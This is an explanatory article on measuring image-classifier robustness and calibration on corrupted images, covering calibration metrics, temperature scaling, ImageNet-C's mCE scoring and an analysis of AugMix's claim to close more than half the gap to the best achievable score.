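# Measuring robustness and calibration on corrupted images, and what counts as the best achievable score

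## What it means for a classifier to be robust and calibrated

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures and output a probability along with the class. How far a user can rely on such a network depends largely on its robustness and calibration. A network is robust if it still picks the right class when the picture is noisy, blurred or badly compressed, and calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

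Researchers test both properties on deliberately corrupted images, and they often summarize a new method by how much of the gap to the best achievable score it closes. That figure depends on which score they treat as achievable. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) claims that its training method closes the gap to the "best possible performance" by more than half in some cases, but does not define the phrase.

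### From logits to confidence

For each image the network computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. For class *k* out of *K* classes with logits *z*,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

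Suppose a network outputs the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The predicted class is cat, and the network's confidence is the probability of that class, 86.7%. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 86.7% of pictures with these logits show a cat. The actual share has to be measured, and it can differ between sets of pictures.

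### When test images differ from training images

Researchers usually test a classifier by setting aside part of a labelled collection, training on the rest and counting errors on the part set aside. The resulting error rate holds for further pictures from the same source, but the source tends to change once the classifier is in use. This change is called dataset shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online services whose data vary with the time of day, the season and popular trends. In medicine, a new machine can cause the shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides from laboratories with different staining protocols, along with changes of place and population.

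A corruption here is an artificial shift that changes how an image looks but not what it shows, so the original label still applies and nobody has to relabel the images. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. But Roschewitz and colleagues caution that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to natural shifts.

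There are two ways to define robustness to corruptions, and they can disagree. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as average accuracy on corrupted inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its label and *c* a corruption drawn from a set *C*. This definition takes an average over corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to the classifier. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) instead calls a network robust to a corruption when its performance on corrupted images is close to its performance on clean ones. If one network's error rises from 40% on clean images to 42% on corrupted ones, and another's rises from 10% to 30%, the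 second network is more robust by the first definition but much less robust by the 2021 paper's definition, which uses each network's clean error as the standard of comparison.

### Calibration, with a worked example

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions made with confidence *p*, exactly the fraction *p* is right:

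$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 80%, then, 80 should be right. The condition covers only the predicted class. A network can satisfy it and still give poor probabilities for its second and third choices, which is a problem where an unlikely class is a dangerous one.

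Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 test images.

| Group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 45 | 90% | +5 points |
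| Middle | 30 | 75% | 18 | 60% | +15 points |
| Low | 20 | 45% | 11 | 55% | −10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference, with each group weighted by its share of the predictions. With *n* predictions in all and $n_b$ of them in group *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right| = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.09$$

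or 9%. The RMS calibration error squares the differences before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2} = \sqrt{0.00125 + 0.00675 + 0.002} = 0.10$$

or 10%. The middle group, with the largest difference, accounts for half of the ECE and for about two thirds of the sum under the square root. The RMS error can never be smaller than the ECE on the same groups, so a figure in one measure is no use as a benchmark for a figure in the other.

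Comparing the overall averages would have hidden most of the problem. Mean confidence over all 100 images is 79% and accuracy is 74%. They differ by only 5 points because the underconfidence in the low group cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. The same cancellation can happen inside a group. Merging the middle and low groups gives one group with a mean confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 58%, and the ECE drops from 9% to 5% with no change in the network. The ECE therefore depends on the grouping, which varies between papers. Guo and colleagues cut the range of confidence into 15 equal intervals, while Hendrycks and colleagues sort predictions by confidence and put 100 in each group. Chance differences within groups also add to the ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated network usually scores above zero on a finite test set.

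Guo and colleagues typically found an ECE between 4% and 10% for the networks of 2017, mostly from overconfidence, and described poor calibration as a fault of modern networks in general. That generalization is now out of date. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers built on foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, with or without a shift.

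### Two scores that also reward knowledge

A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier could give every class 10% on every image. Its confidence and accuracy would both be 10%, so its ECE would be zero even though it had learned nothing about the images. Two older scores avoid this problem. Unlike the ECE, both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

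The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be the case:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if *k* is the true class of image *i* and 0 otherwise. It rewards probabilities close to 1 for the true class and close to 0 for the rest. For the logits 4, 2 and 0 above, the image contributes 0.03 if it shows a cat and 1.53 if it shows a dog.

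Brier scores from two papers can be compared only if they use the same scale. The formula as written runs from 0 to 2, but Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes, as does Lane (2025) in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, which lowers the maximum to 1 or below. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version that uses only the predicted class and equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a term called the refinement. The refinement is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels, and it is small when the network separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. In the table above, if every prediction had exactly its group's mean confidence, the calibration part would be 0.010 and the refinement 0.1665, for a total of 0.1765. Correcting the confidence in each group would therefore lower this Brier score by less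 than 6%. A large relative improvement in calibration error can thus barely change the Brier score.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability that the network gave to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

It rewards a high probability for the true class and punishes confident mistakes without limit. With the same three logits the image costs 0.14 if it shows a cat, 2.14 for a dog and 4.14 for a fox. A probability of exactly zero for the true class makes the whole score infinite, and Lane points out that a few wrongly labelled test images can distort it badly for that reason. (Guo and colleagues write the NLL as a sum instead of a mean, which changes the number and leaves the ranking of models on one test set as it was.)

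### Temperature scaling

The simplest common repair for bad calibration is to divide all of a network's logits by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities before | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Logits after division by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities after | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

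Confidence falls from 86.7% to 66.5%, but the prediction is still cat. Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change their order, so accuracy stays the same. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence towards an equal probability for every class, and a temperature below 1 raises it towards 100%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always keeps the predicted class. They trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

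*T* is set to the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images the network has not trained on. For example, if 100 such images all have the logits 4, 2 and 0, and 67 show cats, 24 dogs and 9 foxes, the mean NLL is 0.98 at *T* = 1, 0.83 at *T* = 2 and 0.89 at *T* = 4, and the minimum lies very close to 2. In a real fitting set the logits differ from image to image, but the search is the same. The search is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the NLL has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one of the fitting images. If the network classifies them all correctly, the NLL keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by chance with a small fitting set, and it makes the network more overconfident.

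Fitting a single number, the temperature, can greatly reduce ECE. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% this way. However, they assumed that the fitting images and the test images come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on clean photographs may not work as well on foggy ones.

### The share of the gap closed

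Error, ECE, RMS calibration error, Brier score and NLL are all better when lower, so one formula covers the claims that papers make about closing gaps:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{old score} - \text{new score}}{\text{old score} - \text{reference score}}$$

The reference score is the score assumed to be the best possible. Suppose a new method lowers the error on corrupted images from 20% to 10%. If the reference is zero, the method has closed 10 of 20 points, or 50% of the gap. If the reference is 5%, it has closed 10 of 15 points, or 67%. If the reference is 12%, the share is 125%, which only means that an error below the assumed best was possible.

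Such values appear in published work on weak-to-strong generalization, where researchers train a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one and call the same ratio "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the ratio to Burns and colleagues and defines its reference as the accuracy of a strong model trained on the true labels, known as the strong ceiling. In one set of results in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scores 11.4% and the ceiling is 19.6%. The conventional method reaches 16.8%, a share of 66%, and the best variant reaches 21.8%, a share of 127%. Readers can interpret the 127% because the paper reports the ceiling.

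The share of the gap closed also depends on the measure. Reducing an RMS calibration error from 20% to 10% closes half of the gap to zero, but it reduces the square of that error from 0.04 to 0.01, which closes three quarters of the gap.

For corrupted images, these are the reference scores in use:

- Zero is the score of a classifier that makes no mistakes or, for calibration, shows no difference between confidence and accuracy.
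- The clean error is the share of the undamaged test images that the model gets wrong.
- The value expected under perfect calibration is the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on a test set of that size.
- The oracle temperature sets the reference at the score a model reaches when researchers fit its temperature with labelled images from the very corruption on which they test it.
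- A model trained on the corruption supplies the score of a network that has seen that kind of damage before.
- People supply the error rate of human observers who classify the same damaged pictures.
- The Bayes error is the error of the best conceivable classifier, which still fails on images that do not determine their class.

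## ImageNet-C: how robustness to corrupted images is scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 photographs researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the benchmark consists of 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four families, each with one extra corruption that is not part of the test.

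| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a moving camera. Where possible, the program varies the corruption, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the corruptions are not perfectly separate. A picture with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight compression damage.

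ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles types of corruption it was not trained on. Its rules therefore allow training on ImageNet, other datasets and other distortions such as uniform noise, but not on the 15 test corruptions. Anyone who does train on them should state this clearly. The four extra corruptions are for choosing settings during development, since tuning a method on the test corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. The rules date from a time when most networks were trained only on ImageNet, and they don't cover how to interpret results from a network trained on billions of web images, some of them presumably blurred or foggy.

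Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the small images in the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100.

### From error rates to mCE

The score starts from the error rate $E_{s,c}^f$ of a classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

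$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + E_{2,c}^f + \dots + E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

This is the corruption error, usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the unweighted average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower scores are better.

AlexNet misclassifies an average of 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise across the five severities. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, has a published corruption error of 80 for this corruption, which corresponds to an average error of about 70.9% (70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80).

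A second score, the relative mCE, measures how much a classifier loses compared with its own performance on clean images. It subtracts the clean error at every severity, for the classifier and for AlexNet alike:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet has one of 43.5%. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1, so the relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error increases more from its clean level. The two scores correspond to the previous section's two definitions of robustness, accuracy under corruption and closeness to clean performance.

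### The score of a model that corruption does not affect

A model can lose no accuracy to corruption and still have an mCE far above 0. Suppose a model misclassifies 22.4% of the clean images, slightly fewer than ResNet-50, and exactly 22.4% of the images under every corruption at every severity. Its corruption error for each of the 15 corruptions is 22.4% divided by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption. The table lists these values, along with ResNet-50's published corruption errors and the error rates they imply, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

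| Corruption | AlexNet error | Corruption error at a constant 22.4% | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 25.3 | 80 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 25.1 | 82 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 24.3 | 83 | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 27.3 | 75 | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 27.1 | 89 | 74% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 28.5 | 78 | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 28.1 | 80 | 64% |
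| Snow | 86.7% | 25.8 | 78 | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 27.1 | 75 | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 27.4 | 66 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 39.6 | 57 | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 26.3 | 71 | 61% |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 34.7 | 85 | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 31.2 | 77 | 55% |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 36.9 | 77 | 47% |
| **Average** | **78.9%** | **29.0** | **76.7** | **61%** |

The unaffected model has an mCE of 29.0. Any model with the same error on corrupted images as on clean ones has an mCE of about 1.293 times that error, by the same division. For ResNet-50, this would be 30.9. To reach an mCE of 0, a model must classify every corrupted image correctly, including corrupted versions of photographs it would get wrong when clean.

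Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and artistically restyled ImageNet images lowers its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. This 7.4-point drop is 10% of the distance to zero, but 16% of the distance to the score ResNet-50 would have if corruption did not increase its error.

A model whose error rate is unaffected by corruption has a relative mCE of 0. A model that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes also scores 0, because it is wrong 99.9% of the time whether or not the images are corrupted. Its ordinary mCE would be 129. A low relative mCE is therefore a good result only if the model's clean error is also low.

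### What the average and the AlexNet divisor hide

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 covers error rates from 32% on brightness to 77% on impulse noise, so a user whose cameras work in the dark would learn little from it. The average can also hide the effects of changing a model. The 2026 paper *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* lists accuracy by corruption for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with and without TDA, a method that adapts it to the test images. Average accuracy is almost the same, 25.7% without TDA and 25.8% with it, but accuracy falls from 13.0% to 9.6% on Gaussian noise and rises from 33.0% to 38.8% on pixelation.

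The divisor also gives the corruptions unequal weight. Reducing the error on brightness by one point lowers the corruption error for brightness by 1.77 points, because AlexNet's error there is only 56.5%. The same reduction on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by only 1.08 points. If one method cuts the error on brightness by 10 points and another cuts the error on impulse noise by 12, the second prevents more mistakes, but the first gets the better mCE. These weights depend on how well one old network handles each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could be used, even one with 100% error on every corruption, which would make the mCE the plain average error.

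Researchers commonly use a plain average for CIFAR-10-C. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, averages accuracy over corruptions and severities for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, without normalizing by AlexNet's error. If corruption doesn't affect a model, its average error equals its clean error. Average error is easy to confuse with mCE. ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61%.

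Two scores called mCE may not be comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, replaces AlexNet with the tested model that has the lowest accuracy on undamaged images. It has two question sets, each with its own reference model, and averages over 49 corruptions. Its best mCE on one of the sets is 62.9, which can't be compared with a 62.9 on ImageNet-C. Its models also rank differently by mCE than by a relative measure.

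Averaging over severities can hide very high error at the highest severity. A model with 20% error at severities 1 to 4 and 100% at severity 5 gets the same corruption error as one with 36% throughout. Studies of test-time adaptation, which adjust a trained model with unlabelled test images, usually avoid this by reporting severity 5 alone, as *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) does for all three datasets. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) instead drop severity 5 when they use ImageNet-C to test ways of removing a concept from a model's internal representation of an image. They say the damage at that level often obscures the object and makes classification impractical, but they base this on how the pictures look and don't measure how many objects remain recognizable. If they are right, part of the error at severity 5 comes from the images rather than the model,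 and the lowest achievable error on a score that includes severity 5 is higher than the clean error suggests.

### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked whether progress on clean images had made networks more robust. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Some networks in between had an even higher relative mCE, such as VGG-11 at 123.3. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed and that higher accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement in mCE.

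The raw error rates support this result, so it is not caused by dividing by AlexNet's scores. Averaged over all corruptions, AlexNet's error rises by about 35 percentage points from its clean level and ResNet-50's by about 37. However, the result depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to 21.1% on corrupted ones, so it keeps 37% of its clean accuracy. ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%, so it keeps 51%. A network with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose, and the relative mCE does not adjust for this.

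The same paper also found networks that improved on both scores. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with several parallel paths in each block, has an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6, although its clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's. The larger ResNeXt-101 reaches 62.2 and 80.1. The larger of two DenseNets also did better, with an mCE of 66.4 compared with 73.4 for the smaller one.

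Repairing the images before classifying them was less reliable. Evening out local contrast and giving ResNet-50 some further training on the processed images lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, but a standard noise-removal program raised it to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that the program blurred fine details in images without noise, which would have cancelled its benefit on the noisy ones.

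### The best scores up to 2026

Changing only the training method while keeping ResNet-50, as AugMix does, has brought modest progress. An archived leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c*, lists a ResNet-50 from 2021 at 65.0, nearly 12 points below the original. Larger models trained on far more data have reached much lower scores.

The most recent figures come mainly from *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's 7-billion-parameter vision model. It compares models by linear probing, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it to recognize the ImageNet classes. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) supplies scores for smaller versions of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The last column below is the mCE each model would have if corruption did not affect it, calculated as 1.293 times the clean error.

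| Model | Training images | Clean error | ImageNet-C score | Score if unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43.5% | 100 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.9% | 76.7 | 30.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 21.0% | 62.2 | 27.2 |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million, no labels | 18.8% | 54.3 | 24.3 |
| DINOv2, large | 142 million, no labels | 13.7% | 31.4 | 17.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 142 million, no labels | 12.7% | 24.1 | 16.4 |
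| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text | 10.9% | 30.0 | 14.1 |
| PEcore | Pictures with text | 10.7% | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion, no labels | 11.6% | 19.6 | 15.0 |

DINOv3's score of 19.6 is the lowest in that comparison but may not be the record for 2026. RobustBench's rankings can't confirm whether it is, because they use accuracy rather than mCE. RobustBench marks entries that used extra training data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage.

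The small and large DINOv2 models give the clearest evidence for the effect of size. Both learned from the same images and the same larger model, and the score falls from 54.3 for the small model to 31.4 for the large one. The step from large to giant is harder to interpret because the image resolution changed too. The small model's score agrees with the one in *DINOv2* (2023), which tested at 224 pixels a side, whereas the DINOv3 paper tested the giant model at 448.

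Neither model size nor the amount of training data alone determines the score. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scores 33.0 in the DINOv3 comparison, worse than the much smaller DINOv2 giant. In the DINOv2 paper, OpenCLIP, which was trained on 2 billion captioned images, scores 45.3, slightly worse than the 43.9 of iBOT, a smaller model trained only on the extended ImageNet collection. DINOv3 has more parameters than DINOv2 and was also trained on more data. *Stranger Things* (2026), a study of how models recognize objects in unusual surroundings, puts its training set at about 1.7 billion images, twelve times as many as DINOv2's. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

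In 2019, a better mCE mostly reflected a lower clean error. That no longer holds among the strongest models. SigLIP 2 has a lower clean error than DINOv3 (10.9% versus 11.6%), but its ImageNet-C score is more than 10 points worse.

The DINOv3 results table lists a score of 19.6 for corruptions, where lower is better, but doesn't specify the scale. If the score is an mCE, DINOv3 would score 15.0 if corruption had no effect, so corruption adds less than 5 points. If it is a plain average error, DINOv3 would score 11.6, its clean error, so corruption adds 8 points. On either scale, DINOv3 does better on corrupted images than the model with a constant 22.4% error, which would have an mCE of 29.0 or an average error of 22.4. A reference score based on one model's clean error is therefore not a limit for a more accurate model.

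## AugMix: the claim to have closed more than half of the gap

AugMix is a data augmentation method that randomly alters training images so that a network learns from more varied images than the dataset contains. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that it improves robustness and uncertainty measures, and in some cases closes more than half of the gap between earlier methods and the "best possible performance". Their tables support this for classification error on CIFAR-10-C, especially if the error on clean images counts as the best possible. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C the improvement is much smaller. AugMix's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C is less than half that of standard training, but only a quarter lower than that of the best earlier method.

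### How AugMix alters an image

*Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) lists the nine simple operations that AugMix uses. Five are geometric: rotation, plus shearing and shifting along each axis. The other four change pixel values. Solarizing inverts the bright pixels, posterizing reduces the number of shades, and equalizing and autocontrast spread the brightness over a wider range. If an operation has a strength, such as the angle of a rotation, AugMix picks it at random each time.

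It makes an altered image in four steps:

1. Draw three weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from a Dirichlet distribution. At the default setting every such triple is equally likely.
2. Build three chains of operations, each starting from the original image. For each chain, draw three operations and apply only the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using the weights from step 1.
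4. Draw a number *m* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which by default makes all values equally likely. Blend the original image with the average, giving the original a weight of *m*.

In symbols, with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the three chains turn it into 140, 60 and 110. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 110. If *m* is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110 = 104.

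The blending keeps the altered image recognizable. A long chain of operations gives more variety than a single operation, but it can distort a picture so much that the result no longer looks like anything in the dataset. AugMix limits each chain to three operations and gets its variety from combining chains. The original image also makes up half of the result on average, since *m* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

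### The consistency loss

For every training image, AugMix makes two altered versions and runs all three pictures through the network. The network learns to give the right class for the original and similar probabilities for all three. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three sets of probabilities, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, *y* is the label and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, take the average *M* of the three sets of probabilities, then average their distances from *M*:

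$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_0 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_2 \| M]\big), \qquad \text{KL}[p \| M] = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

For example, a network telling cats from dogs might give "cat" 90% on the original and 70% and 50% on the altered versions. The average is 70%, the three distances are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and the divergence is 0.068. The divergence would be zero if the network gave the same prediction for all three pictures, even a wrong one, so the classification loss is still necessary.

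The divergence measures how much information a prediction gives about which of the three pictures it came from. It therefore can't exceed log 3 (about 1.10), so a single badly distorted image has a limited effect on training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with one altered version worked less well than using two, and that adding a third helped little.

*AugMix* describes its method as requiring limited computation, but the consistency loss requires processing three images instead of one. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) left out this loss when comparing AugMix with their own method, because it needs at least three times the memory.

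### What each component contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, using different parts of the method to separate their effects. Standard training here means only random flips and crops. "Random operations" means the same nine operations with random choices and strengths but no mixing. They call this control Random AutoAugment.

| Training | Random operations | Mixing | Consistency loss | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
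|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | No | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random AutoAugment | Yes | No | No | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random AutoAugment with consistency loss | Yes | No | Yes | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | Yes | Yes | No | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| AugMix | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11.2% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the error falls by 15.7 points, and the random operations alone account for 9.9 of them. Adding the consistency loss to these operations lowers the error by a further 2.3 points, and adding mixing instead lowers it by 3.9. Adding both lowers it by 5.8, slightly less than the sum of the separate reductions. On CIFAR-100-C, adding both lowers the error by 7.7 points, more than the sum of the separate reductions of 2.8 and 3.8.

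On the larger ImageNet-C dataset, however, most of AugMix's improvement depends on the mixing and the consistency loss. Random AutoAugment lowers the mCE of ResNet-50 from 80.6 to only 76.1, while AugMix lowers it to 68.4.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that combining AugMix with Mixup, an older method that blends pairs of different training images, raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that heavier blending more often produces images that no longer match their labels.

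### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

The nine operations come from AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of image operations that gives the best accuracy on validation images. To comply with the rules of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues removed AutoAugment's contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture, and avoided all noise and blur. They made the same exclusions in the version of AutoAugment they compared against, so it gained no advantage from overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

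The training operations are still not fully separate from the test corruptions. Amerehi and Healy point to earlier findings that posterizing resembles JPEG compression and that shearing and shifting resemble blur. Mixing may make the training images even more like the corrupted test images. Averaging a picture with a shifted copy doubles its edges, much as camera motion does, and averaging it with a partly inverted copy reduces its contrast.

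The results on ImageNet-C fit this explanation. AugMix's largest improvements over Random AutoAugment, which uses the same operations without mixing, are on contrast (a corruption error of 58 instead of 75), motion blur (66 instead of 82) and zoom blur (66 instead of 81). On JPEG compression it improves only from 72 to 69. It also improves by 5 points on each of the three kinds of noise, although none of its operations adds noise. AugMix also has the consistency loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

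### How much of the gap AugMix closed

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to defining "best possible performance" in the caption to a graph of ResNeXt's errors on CIFAR-10-C, where they write that AugMix halves the error rate of earlier methods and approaches the clean error rate. This suggests two possible reference scores, zero error and the clean error rate.

The table below applies both to the published AugMix results. The shares are calculated from those results and do not appear in the paper. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the earlier score is that of the best earlier method in the same results table. The "unaffected" score is what AugMix would get if corruption made no difference. For classification error, this is AugMix's error on clean images; for ImageNet-C, the mCE of 29.0 from the previous section; and for calibration, AugMix's RMS calibration error on clean images.

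| Measure | Earlier score | AugMix | Share closed, reference 0 | Unaffected score | Share closed, reference unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C error, mean of four networks | 23.5 (Mixup) | 12.5 | 47% | 5.1 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10-C error, ResNeXt only | 22.6 (Mixup) | 10.9 | 52% | 4.2 | 64% |
| CIFAR-100-C error, mean of four networks | 52.5 (AutoAugment) | 38.3 | 27% | Not reported | – |
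| ImageNet-C mCE, ResNet-50 | 72.7 (AutoAugment) | 68.4 | 6% | 29.0 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10-C RMS calibration error, mean of four networks | 11.4 (Mixup) | 8.5 | 25% | 3.6 | 37% |
| The same, compared with standard training | 23.0 (standard) | 8.5 | 63% | 3.6 | 75% |

The claim holds for CIFAR-10-C error, whether the gap is measured against zero or against each network's own clean error. Measured against zero, AugMix closes 39% of the gap on the All Convolutional Network, 48% on DenseNet, just under 50% on Wide ResNet and 52% on ResNeXt. Only ResNeXt exceeds half, but that is enough because the claim covers only "some cases". Measured against clean error, the shares are 53%, 60%, 64% and 64%, all above half.

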